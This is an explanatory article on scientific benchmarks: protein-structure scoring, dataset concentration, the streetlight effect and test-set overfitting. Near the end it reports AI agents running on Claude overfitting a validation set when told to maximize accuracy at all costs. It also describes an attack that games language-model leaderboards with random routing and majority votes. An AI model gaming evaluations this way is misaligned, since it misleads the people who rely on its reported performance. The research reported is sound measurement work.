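The main score for single proteins is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted shape over the experimental one and counts how many amino acids are close to their true positions, using one carbon atom to mark each amino acid. It does this for four distances, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre):

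GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

The protein structure contest scores a prediction by averaging the percentages of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. If those percentages are 40, 65, 85 and 95, the score is about 71. Moult has described a score of around 90 as comparable to experimental results. The larger distances give some credit to a model with the right overall shape but poor details, which mattered when few models had good details.

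### From slow years to AlphaFold

The early rounds of CASP brought clear progress, especially for proteins that resembled one with a known structure. Proteins without such a relative were much harder to predict. The best team's median score on them stayed at about 40 or below from 2006 to 2016, which showed that the field was still a long way from a solution.

Towards the end of that decade, programs did get better at one part of the problem, predicting which amino acids touch in the folded protein. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing many related sequences can suggest which pairs are in contact. For the hardest proteins, the best programs' contact predictions were right 27% of the time in 2014 and 47% in 2016.

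DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, first entered the protein structure contest in 2018. Its program, AlphaFold, used a neural network to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids and then looked for a shape that fitted them. It produced models that DeepMind classed as highly accurate for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, compared with 14 for the next best team. Its median score on these targets was a little under 60.

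For the 2020 contest, DeepMind replaced its earlier system with a network that predicts the positions of the atoms from the sequences. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the hardest ones. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. Moult and the other organisers concluded that the problem was largely solved for single protein chains.

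The proteins change with every round and some sets are harder than others, so scores from different years aren't strictly comparable. But AlphaFold 2 was also far ahead of about a hundred other teams on the same proteins. Its model of one protein also helped Andrei Lupas, a biologist who served as an assessor. He had spent about ten years trying to work out that protein's structure from his laboratory's X-ray data, and with the model as a guide, his group did it in half an hour.

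DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021 and later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for protein structure prediction and to David Baker for designing new proteins.

DeepMind didn't enter the 2022 round, but most of the leading teams built on its program. That year the accuracy of models of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, roughly doubled on one of the main measures. The latest round with published assessments was CASP16, in 2024. For single protein domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins, the assessors found that the field had predicted the overall fold of every target. Complexes of antibodies with the molecules they bind were still difficult to predict, and predictions for RNA molecules were poor unless a similar structure was already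 known.

### What a good CASP score leaves open

GDT uses one atom for each amino acid, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the side chains, which often determine what binds to a protein, are in the right place. Assessors use other measures for side chains. The main contest also compares each prediction with one experimental structure, but many proteins switch between shapes as they work. CASP has added other tests, including some for proteins with several shapes and for proteins bound to drug-like molecules.

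CASP also doesn't test whether a program can explain how a protein folds. AlphaFold predicts the final structure, and biologists still study how proteins reach it. The contest's targets come from laboratories that managed to determine a structure, so they aren't a random sample of proteins, and proteins without a stable shape rarely appear. CASP doesn't measure whether a structure leads to a useful drug, which also depends on the drug's toxicity, how the body absorbs it, and whether it acts on the right protein.

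### Why the results differed

The most convincing explanation is how closely each score matched its goal. Biologists wanted accurate structures, and GDT measures that accuracy. Netflix wanted people to find something they would enjoy and to keep subscribing. Amatriain calls the error in predicted ratings a proxy, which the company chose because it was easier to measure, so it matched the goal less closely from the start. But raising GDT from 30 to 40 on the hardest proteins still left models too inaccurate for most purposes, and they became useful mainly when their scores approached those of experiments.

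Fresh test items also made a difference, mainly by letting organisers change the tasks. CASP collects new proteins for each round, so its organisers can drop tasks that have become easy and add others, such as complexes and RNA. Netflix's ratings ended in 2005 and the question stayed the same, so the contest couldn't follow the company into streaming. Its secret test set did limit the benefit of tuning entries to the leaderboard. The winners' RMSE was 0.8554 on the leaderboard's quiz set and 0.8567 on the test set. The test set's target was 0.0009 higher because its ratings were harder to predict, so tuning accounts for perhaps 0.0004 of the 0.0013 gap.

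CASP's participants also had a growing public archive. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures, and journals later began requiring authors to deposit the structures they published. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold on them. Recommender researchers had one company's data from one period, and privacy problems prevented a second release.

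For protein structure prediction, the archive of known structures may have mattered more than the contest. CASP had held 12 rounds before DeepMind entered, and the neural networks and computing power that AlphaFold needed came largely from elsewhere. A company with the same data could probably have built AlphaFold without CASP, but it would have had more trouble convincing biologists that the program worked. Netflix got two useful algorithms within a year of starting its contest. If the company had ended the contest then, people might now remember it as a success.

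## Do shared datasets change what researchers work on?

Research on recommendation boomed during the Netflix Prize and stayed focused on the contest's question afterwards, which suggests that the dataset steered the field. But online shopping and streaming were growing at the same time, so the research would probably have grown without the prize too.

The idea that shared datasets direct research combines three claims, which need different evidence.

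| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Researchers concentrate on a few datasets | Counts of how often they use each dataset, over several years |
| Benchmarks cause researchers to concentrate | A comparison with what they would have worked on without the benchmark |
| Concentration draws effort away from better problems | The same comparison, plus some way to value the problems they neglected |

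Counts can't show that a benchmark caused a change in what researchers work on. A benchmark could also redirect a whole field without harm, if it led people to work on a good problem.

### Measuring concentration

The most thorough count is still by Koch and colleagues, and Freiesleben and Zezulka cited it for this point in 2025. In June 2021 Koch's team downloaded the records of Papers With Code, which listed 4,384 datasets and 60,647 papers that used them. The site labelled papers with tasks, such as face recognition or image generation, and the team treated the papers on each task as a community. They kept 133 tasks with more than 34 papers each, because their measures are unreliable for small groups. The site sometimes linked a paper to a dataset only because the paper mentioned the dataset's name several times, so they also dropped links between papers and datasets that had no task in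 common. That left 26,691 papers, which used 2,063 datasets a total of 49,008 times.

To measure concentration they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if a community uses all its datasets equally often and 1 if it uses only one of them. If xᵢ is the number of times the community uses dataset i, and it has n datasets, then

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n × total uses)

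Suppose a community uses four datasets 70, 20, 5 and 5 times. The differences between the six pairs are 50, 65, 65, 15, 15 and 0, which add up to 210. The formula counts every pair in both orders, so the numerator is 420. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800, so G is 420 / 800 = 0.525.

With four datasets, G can't exceed 0.75 even if everyone uses the same one. Koch and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying G by n/(n − 1), here 4/3, which gives 0.70.

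By 2020 the corrected Gini of the median task was 0.60. For comparison, the Gini for income was about 0.41 in the United States and 0.63 in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures. Koch and colleagues estimated with a statistical model that the Gini for tasks rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for each task's size, its age and other lasting differences between tasks. A community whose four datasets went from 54, 25, 11 and 10 uses to 60, 25, 10 and 5 would show a rise of that size and end up at 0.60. That is a noticeable change over five years, though the three less-used datasets would still account for 40% of uses.

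The trend was always significantly weaker in language processing than elsewhere, and its size and even its direction there depended on how the researchers set up the model. So the study provides no firm evidence that language researchers were concentrating on fewer datasets.

### What a rising Gini can hide

Koch and colleagues describe their result as concentration on "fewer and fewer datasets", but the Gini coefficient can rise while the number of datasets grows. Suppose the community whose four datasets have 70, 20, 5 and 5 uses gains ten more, and researchers use each new one once. The most popular dataset's share falls from 70% to 64%, but the corrected Gini rises from 0.70 to 0.82 because the community now has many datasets that hardly anyone uses. A rise can therefore mean that researchers are abandoning the less popular datasets, or that they are producing new ones that few people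 use.

Research on satellite imagery shows how a Gini alone can mislead. Corley and colleagues calculated a Gini of 0.51 for the field's benchmarks, not far below the median in Koch's data, although the field has no common test. On average, only 27% of the benchmarks in a paper were among the ten most popular. The number of benchmarks that appeared in just one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025, while the Gini stayed about the same after 2023. Koch's 133 communities probably include some that agree on a few tests and others with a long list of neglected ones.

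Papers With Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera, so nobody can update the count from the site, though its data remain public. Its coverage of papers from before 2015 was limited, and volunteers drew up its list of tasks. Koch and colleagues checked whether their results depended on such choices and found that the overall trend mostly held.

### Borrowed datasets

The same records show that communities often test their methods on data made for another purpose. In the median task, 57.8% of the papers' dataset use involved datasets from other tasks. The figure was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language processing. Most of the different datasets used in the median task (62.5%) had been made for that task, but researchers used them less than the borrowed ones. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.5% of papers tested on datasets made for generating images.

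In a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, Bernard Koch attributed this partly to the need to look legitimate, which also keeps researchers on established benchmarks.

Borrowing a dataset from another task doesn't clearly support the idea that datasets decide what people work on. Someone who tests an image generator on ImageNet probably chose the problem before the dataset. The dataset still affects how they pursue the problem, since it determines which images the generator learns to imitate and what counts as success, but the choice of problem may have come from somewhere else.

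### A dozen institutions

Koch and colleagues also traced each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. Datasets from twelve institutions, mostly in the West, accounted for more than half of 43,140 uses. This count left out CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because the database of affiliations didn't include the dissertation that introduced them. With those included, seven institutions would have accounted for more than half.

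Koch and colleagues suggest that this lets a few universities, companies and governments shape the field's agenda, though they say they didn't test the idea. Face recognition gives some reason for concern. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the sole funders of four of the eight most popular datasets, and those four made up about a third of all use. Two of the eight had been withdrawn by 2021, including MS-Celeb-1M after a controversy over privacy.

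Koch and colleagues accept that the concentration also has innocent explanations. A community has to work on a benchmark for some time to find out whether it is any good. Some data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars, are available to only a few institutions, and in the interview Koch said that a really good dataset can cost millions of dollars to make. He also stressed that "we're not really assessing whether these types of problems are occurring", meaning distorted progress and ethical harm. Their study measured how exposed the field was to those risks, and Koch called testing for real distortion an obvious next step.

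### Popular problems attract benchmarks

A benchmark can make a problem popular by making it easier to work on. But the problem may also become popular first, and then some of the people working on it build a test that others use. Either way, the records show a widely used benchmark and a growing number of papers on its topic.

Language models are a good example of the second process, in which benchmarks follow researchers' interest. Interest in language models surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a product rather than a benchmark, in late 2022. The share of papers introducing benchmarks has grown faster since 2022, and the ten most common themes of these papers are almost all about language models (*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, 2026). Submissions to the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, a leading machine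 learning conference, reached 1,995 in 2025. NeurIPS (2025) reports that 84% of the track's accepted papers introduced new datasets and that their topics followed the main conference's turn to language models. These benchmarks may since have influenced which abilities of language models people study.

Introducing a benchmark doesn't reliably win attention either. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compares papers on language model safety that introduce a benchmark with papers that don't. Among papers on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, the benchmark papers did better on several measures, including stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Among papers on hallucination, where models state falsehoods with confidence, the benchmark papers' averages were less than 60% of the other papers' on most measures. Because the study compares papers rather than topics, it is only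 weak evidence about what steers a field.

A better test would compare how a topic changes after a benchmark appears with how a similar topic without one changes over the same period. Suppose the first topic goes from 100 papers a year to 300, and the second goes from 100 to 250. The estimated effect of the benchmark is then 50 of the 200 extra papers. This estimate is valid only if the two topics would have grown at the same pace without the benchmark, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers usually test it by checking whether the topics grew at the same pace before the benchmark appeared.

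No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made this comparison for the release of a benchmark. The closest is *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025), which compares the number of publications in different fields of computer science in the five years before and after deep learning took off in 2012. Publications involving deep learning increased greatly, especially in computer vision and language processing. But a check of the years from 2002 to 2011 found that most fields other than classical AI had not been growing in step, so the method can't show how much of the increase deep learning caused. The paper also studies a technology rather than a dataset. Because deep learning broke through at the 2012 ImageNet contest, even a reliable result for that year would have mixed the effect of the method with that of the dataset.

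### The streetlight model

The best causal evidence comes from economists who studied how data steer searches in general. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024, revised June 2025), Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues combine a mathematical model, a laboratory experiment and 40 years of data on disease genes. The effect is named after a joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. The researchers argue that accurate information about one decent option can leave a group worse off than no information, even if everyone behaves rationally.

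In one version of their model, five people choose among five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Everyone chooses once, learns the value of every project that anyone chose, and then chooses again. People who choose the same project each get its full value, much as several scientists can build on the same discovery.

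An unknown project is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.6 on average. With no information, the five people each start on a different project and then all move to the best one. The chance that at least one project is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the best project is worth 11.0 on average. So each person can expect 3.6 from their first project and 11.0 from the best one, or 14.6 in total.

Now suppose everybody knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Someone who chooses it twice gets 12. Someone who tries an unknown project gets 3.6 on average in the first round, and in the second gets 15 if it was a success and falls back on the known project if it wasn't:

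3.6 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 6 = 11.4

Since 12 is more than 11.4, everyone chooses the known project, and nobody finds a project worth 15. Each person ends up with 12 instead of 14.6.

The information did no harm by itself. If all five had ignored the known project in the first round and tried the other four, they could have expected about 14.9 each, slightly more than with no information. But each person prefers to leave exploring to others, because the explorer bears the burden while everybody benefits from what the explorer learns.

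The effect requires an option that is good but not the best, and breakthroughs that are neither too common nor too rare. If they are common, people explore anyway, and if they are very rare, the group is right to stay with what it knows. Competition weakens the effect, because latecomers have to look elsewhere if a project rewards only the first few people who choose it.

### Gems in the laboratory

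In December 2024 the economists tested the model online with 180 participants recruited through the University of Vienna. Groups of five looked for gems in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond, with values such as 1, 6 and 11, respectively. As in the model, everyone chose twice and learned the results of the first choice before making the second. In some rounds, the players also saw the contents of one mountain at the start.

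| Gem shown at the start | Hidden mountains explored | Rounds in which someone found a diamond, if there was one | Share of the maximum payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| Topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| Ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| Diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

These are averages from the 480 rounds in which several players could earn the full value of the same gem. Showing a ruby roughly halved exploration, and groups missed the diamond in more than half of the rounds that had one. Their earnings fell by only about 5%, because the ruby gave them a good first round. The players explored more than the model predicts, since rational players would all have chosen the ruby at these values. More cautious players were less likely to try an unknown mountain.

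When only three players could profit from the same mountain, the ruby no longer lowered earnings, but it still reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points. When only the first player could profit, the effect disappeared.

In the diamond row, showing people the best option stopped nearly all exploration and gave them the best results. If benchmarks work like the information in this game, a field that concentrates on one dataset may be wasting its effort or using it very well, and we can't tell which from the concentration alone.

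### Disease genes

The gene study tests whether something similar happens in science. Humans have more than 19,000 genes that code for proteins, and scientists search them for the causes of diseases. Two rare diseases illustrate Hoelzemann and colleagues' idea. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Scientists followed up that link for years, but the cause is a different gene, ABCA1, identified in 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, early work found only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the gene responsible in 1991, with a similar number of publications.

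For a systematic test, the economists used DisGeNET, a database of published links between genes and diseases that scores each link by the strength of its evidence. They classed links in the top 10% of scores as breakthroughs, the next 30% as medium and the rest as low. They then compared diseases whose strongest link found before 2000 was medium with diseases whose strongest link found before 2000 was low.

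In the main analysis of 4,760 diseases, an early find of medium value lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 10.5 percentage points. The other results suggest a fall from roughly 49% to 38%. Scientists also explored about 20% fewer new genes per paper, and breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer. The paper's summary gives a larger drop of 16 percentage points and a delay of almost three years, but these figures match the analysis of diseases with more than 25 publications. The estimated effect on breakthroughs depends heavily on choices such as which diseases to include.

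| Analysis | Change in chance of a breakthrough (percentage points) | Change in new genes per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | −10.5 | −0.14 |
| Only diseases with more than 25 papers | −16.2 | −0.11 |
| All diseases with more than 5 papers | −4.3 (could be chance) | −0.21 |
| Gene scores from 2015 instead of 2020 | −4.9 (borderline) | −0.15 |
| Early period ends in 1995 | −2.4 (could be chance) | −0.15 |
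| Breakthrough means the top 5% | −2.3 (could be chance) | −0.11 |

The fall in exploration is much more stable than the fall in breakthroughs. In the years after scientists found the first medium-value gene for a disease, they explored 24% fewer new genes per paper than average, and exploration hadn't been falling beforehand. So a promising early result probably narrows the search, but it is less certain how often the narrower search misses something important.

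Diseases with a medium early find may also differ from the others in ways nobody measured. Some may have no high-value gene to find. Among diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, an early medium find was still associated with a longer delay. Exploration dropped in the years just after the find, but did not differ over the whole period.

### Genes that mice share

To get closer to cause and effect, Hoelzemann and colleagues used what economists call an instrument, in this case something that influenced which genes scientists studied early but had nothing to do with how hard the disease was to solve. Their instrument was based on whether a human gene has a counterpart in mice. Genes that do are cheaper to study because scientists can experiment on the animals, and scientists were about 27% more likely to have studied them before 2000.

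The instrument is the share of a disease's mouse-matched candidate genes that turn out to be of medium value. This share was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. If scientists start with the mouse-matched genes because they are convenient, a higher share should make an early medium-value find more likely. In the data, when the share rises by ten percentage points, the chance that the best early find is of medium value rises by about seven points.

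Using only this part of the variation, the economists estimated that an early medium find lowers the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points and delays it by 16 years. These estimates are much larger than the earlier ones, mainly because the comparison group is different. The main analysis compares medium finds with low ones, while the instrument compares them with all other diseases, including those that already had a breakthrough before 2000 and so were certain to count as having one.

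The instrument may also affect breakthroughs directly, not only through early finds, because a disease in which most mouse-matched genes are of medium value has fewer left that could be of high value. The DisGeNET score, which has a maximum of 1, includes up to 0.1 points for the number of publications and 0.2 for evidence from mice or rats. A gene's value therefore partly reflects how much attention scientists paid to it and whether it was convenient to study in mice, which is what the study is meant to explain. The instrument supports the direction of the effect, but the 60-point figure is not a reliable guide to its size.

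### From genes to benchmarks

The mouse genes are the closest parallel to benchmarks in the study. A benchmark makes a task easier to work on, as a mouse counterpart does for a human gene, and scientists did turn first to the genes with mouse counterparts. Convenience isn't the only explanation, since a gene that humans and mice have both kept since their common ancestor is more likely to do something important. Still, this is good evidence that convenient tools influence what scientists study, which makes it plausible that benchmarks do too.

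The streetlight effect itself applies less directly to benchmarks. In the model, people learn the value of one project, whereas a benchmark scores any method that anyone tries on a task. A benchmark therefore makes it easier to explore new methods for its task, but it also makes tasks without a benchmark less attractive. One might expect benchmarks to encourage exploration of methods within a task and discourage exploration of new tasks, though Koch and Peterson have since argued that benchmarks narrow the choice of methods as well.

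Competition could weaken the effect in machine learning. A leaderboard has one top place, and a group that can't reach it has a reason to look for another problem. In the gene data, an early medium find lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 16.5 percentage points for the quarter of diseases with the fewest scientists, and by 4.4 points for the quarter with the most, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The penalty for coming second is also smaller in research than in the laboratory game. According to Hoelzemann and colleagues, scientists who publish a finding second get about 79% as many citations as those who were first, and a group that narrowly misses the state of the art can often still publish its method.

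Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend that funders pay for "floodlights" that cover a whole field, such as the Human Genome Project, instead of data on a few promising targets. In machine learning, this would mean a wide range of tests rather than one dominant dataset. But spreading work across many datasets can make models hard to compare, as in satellite imagery, where nobody can rank them.

The claim that benchmarks draw effort away from better problems is the hardest to carry over from genetics to machine learning. Scientists eventually learned which genes mattered, so the economists could look back and see what the search had missed. Machine learning has no comparable record of which problems were worth working on. Critics can point to neglected problems, such as Kenneth Church's example of agreement between distant words in a sentence, but neural networks later solved much of that one.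 If language researchers had left the mainstream in the 1990s to work on it, they might have solved it sooner, or they might have spent 20 years on rules that neural networks made unnecessary.

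## Are gains on a shared test set real?

A benchmark can draw people to the right problem and still mislead them about how well they are solving it. If researchers keep adjusting their methods to the same test examples, scores can rise without the methods improving on new examples. This is called overfitting to the test set. ImageNet is an obvious place to look for it, because researchers have scored their models on the same 50,000 validation images for more than a decade.

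Textbooks tell researchers to use the test set once, at the end, but many use it throughout. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, checks the validation score after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version of the model. "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning," wrote Moritz Hardt in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (October 2026) investigates why benchmarks worked anyway.

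### How far a score can be wrong

A method's score on a test set can differ by luck from its true accuracy, which is what it would get on an unlimited supply of examples of the same kind. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives the example of using hundreds of foods to explain blood pressure. Some foods will seem to matter by chance, and an analyst who picks those and checks them on the same patients will seem to confirm the link. Researchers who try many methods on one test set and keep the best likewise favour those whose scores were raised by luck.

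Suppose researchers fix one method before anyone has seen the n test examples. A result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score is off by more than ε to

2 × e^(−2nε²)

With k methods, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this chance equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With probability 1 − δ, every one of the k scores is within ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)) of its true value, where n is the number of test examples. For 1,000 methods, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.0103, or about one percentage point. For a million methods, ε is still only 1.3 points, because k appears only inside the logarithm.

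This bound no longer holds once researchers use earlier scores to choose their next method. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

The final list beats 50% on this test and would get about 50% on any other. Random lists that beat 50% on 50,000 questions do so by only about 0.18 points on average, but the majority vote combines these lucky margins into a larger one. With k lists and n questions, the larger margin grows in proportion to √(k/n). For 1,000 lists, a rough calculation for this attack gives a margin of about 3 points.

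| Number of methods (k), with 50,000 examples | Error bound if fixed in advance | √(k/n) | Gain from the random-answer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 points | 4.5 points | about 1 point |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 14 points | about 3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.1 points | 45 points | about 10 points |

Ordinary researchers don't submit random answers, but they read each other's scores and build on whatever worked. Only new test examples can show how much this inflates their scores.

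### The ImageNet retest

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure. They took Flickr photographs uploaded around the same time as the originals, had Mechanical Turk workers check them under similar instructions, and selected 10,000. They also made a 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10, then ran existing models on both new sets.

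| Model | Original ImageNet accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |

The accuracy of models' first answers fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in almost the same order. On the contest's more generous top-5 measure, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

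Chance can't explain drops of this size, because a score on 10,000 images is rarely off by more than a point. Newer models lost slightly less than older ones, whereas overfitting should have made them lose the most, since their makers had built on more rounds of tuning. Each extra point on the original test came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

The stronger models' smaller losses are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that makes few errors has fewer points to lose. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's did not quite double. Recht and colleagues also used a statistical scale that accounts for differences in starting error, and on that scale strong and weak models lost about the same amount. There is still no sign that tuning inflated the newer scores more than the older ones.

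Accuracy probably fell because the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who said each image fitted its category, then built three test sets from the same pool of photographs. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when the new set had matching shares, 3.2 points lower when each image needed a share of at least 70%, and 2.1 points higher when the set used the images workers chose most often. Scores varied by 14 points across the three sets, although all of them had correct labels.

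Even the matched set was probably harder than intended. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces this to the small number of votes per image, which gives only a rough estimate of the share of workers who would accept it. Some images that half of all workers would accept will, by luck, be accepted by 70% of a small group. If the pool contains many such images, a set that looks matched will include too many of them.

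The retest can't rule out that tuning inflated every score by the same amount, which would make the scores wrong but leave the ranking right. A later experiment by Hardt's group used entirely different data. ImageNot has the same size and number of categories as ImageNet, but its images come from a noisy collection of web pages, and software picked them by their captions. The researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount.

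### 120 Kaggle competitions

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder images by studying Kaggle contests. Like Netflix, Kaggle usually splits a contest's test examples at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the contest, but their private scores decide the winners. Neither part is harder except by chance, so if contestants overfit, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

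The study covered 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 entries each. The largest contest scored by accuracy drew 35,247 entries, and its public part had about 249,000 examples. With that many entries (k) and examples (n), √(k/n) is 38 points, but the public and private scores were almost identical. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average public and private scores were within two points of each other, and either was about as likely to be higher.

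Five contests had larger gaps. In one, the split wasn't random, and the other four had tiny test sets, such as 90 public examples or brain recordings from only seven people. Overfitting appeared among the top 10% of entries in some contests, but in the largest ones it was about a point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Individual teams can still overfit by tuning their models to the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest with nearly 2,000 participants on data related to the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. The team that led the public ranking had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth.

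Kaggle results may understate overfitting to shared test sets elsewhere. Kaggle awards prizes on the private score, which gives contestants a reason not to overfit to the public one, and it limits how often they can submit. A researcher who reports an ImageNet validation score has neither constraint. On Kaggle itself, the 2019 findings still seem to hold. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, reports that public and private scores generally move together, though both can vary considerably.

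### Why heavy reuse did little harm

Blum and Hardt's explanation comes from the Ladder, a method they designed for contests. It releases a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by a set margin, and then it rounds the score. If the best score so far is 80% and the margin is one point, a contestant whose entry gets 80.6% sees 80% again, while an entry that gets 81.3% appears as 81%.

With a one-point margin, the displayed score can rise at most about 100 times, however many entries arrive. Contestants therefore learn very little about the test set, and what they learn can lead to only a limited number of different entries. The bound for methods fixed in advance applies to that whole collection. For k entries and n test examples, the guaranteed limit on the error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, so going from 1,000 entries to a million raises it by only about a quarter.

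Blum and Hardt ran their attack on a simulated contest with 4,000 public labels. Under Kaggle's usual scoring, the final entry scored far better than chance on those labels but got only about half of 8,000 other labels right. Under the Ladder, their own scoring method, the bias stayed small. When they used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the top ten barely changed. The Ladder is less safe with little data, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports severe overfitting when the test set is small.

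Nobody runs the Ladder on ImageNet, but researchers who use the test set only to check whether a new method clearly beats the old best are in effect following it. Researchers plausibly do something close to this, since a field mostly copies methods that set records. But the people who run a failed experiment still see its exact score, which the Ladder would hide.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested whether the exact scores matter. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude developed models for eight tasks, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The agents could check their work on a validation set for up to several hundred rounds, and the researchers kept another set that the agents never saw. Scores on the two sets stayed close. In a second run, the agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best, and their models did as well as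 in the first run or better on all eight tasks.

Bertran and colleagues think reusing a test set does little harm because good methods are simple to describe. They had a program summarise each improved method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room for facts about particular test examples. They then gave the summary to a new agent that had never seen the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent's model came within 5% of the original or beat it.

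The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". Under those instructions, 38 of 102 saved versions did over 10% better on the validation set than on the unseen one, and new agents could not reproduce the advantage. So the protection against overfitting depends on people not trying to cheat. The experiment also covers only one project at a time, whereas ImageNet's users have been learning from each other for years.

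Similarity between models may also reduce overfitting to a shared test set. If two image classifiers agree on most images, testing both reveals little more than testing one, so testing a thousand similar models carries less risk of overfitting than testing a thousand unrelated ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found, both in theory and in experiments, that this similarity lets researchers reuse a test set more times before its results become unreliable.

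Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of tuning models on the test set, which textbooks warn against. They trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks and chose settings such as the learning rate once with a separate validation set and once with the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised scores on all five benchmarks, but by less than other sources of chance, such as how the data was split. The ranking hardly changed when every model had this advantage, but the comparison was unfair when only some did. Each search tried only 30 combinations of settings, so the result applies better to routine tuning than to a determined effort to get the top score.

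### Several scores at once

The Ladder argument assumes a single ranking, so it is weaker for language models, which are usually scored on many tasks. Suppose Model A gets 90% in coding and 10% in maths, Model B gets 60% in both, and Model C gets 10% in coding and 90% in maths. If the benchmark averages the two scores, only B beats A's record. But a user who cares only about maths will see C as the new best. With more tasks, more entries set some kind of record, and each one reveals more about the test set.

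In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that the size of the test set needed to guard against the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. They also attacked four language model benchmarks. Each of their entries was a program that sent every question to one of two existing models at random, and the final entry combined these programs by majority vote. The final entry gained by matching questions to the model that happened to be right on them, though neither model had improved. When the benchmark revealed only new records in the average score, the final entry came first on the test questions but not on unseen ones in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the benchmark revealed each entry's task scores unless an earlier entry had beaten it on every task.

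These attacks used up to 32,768 entries, and the test questions stayed hidden. Allouah and Duchi say it is unknown how often the problem arises in ordinary development, but companies now have strong commercial reasons to top such rankings.

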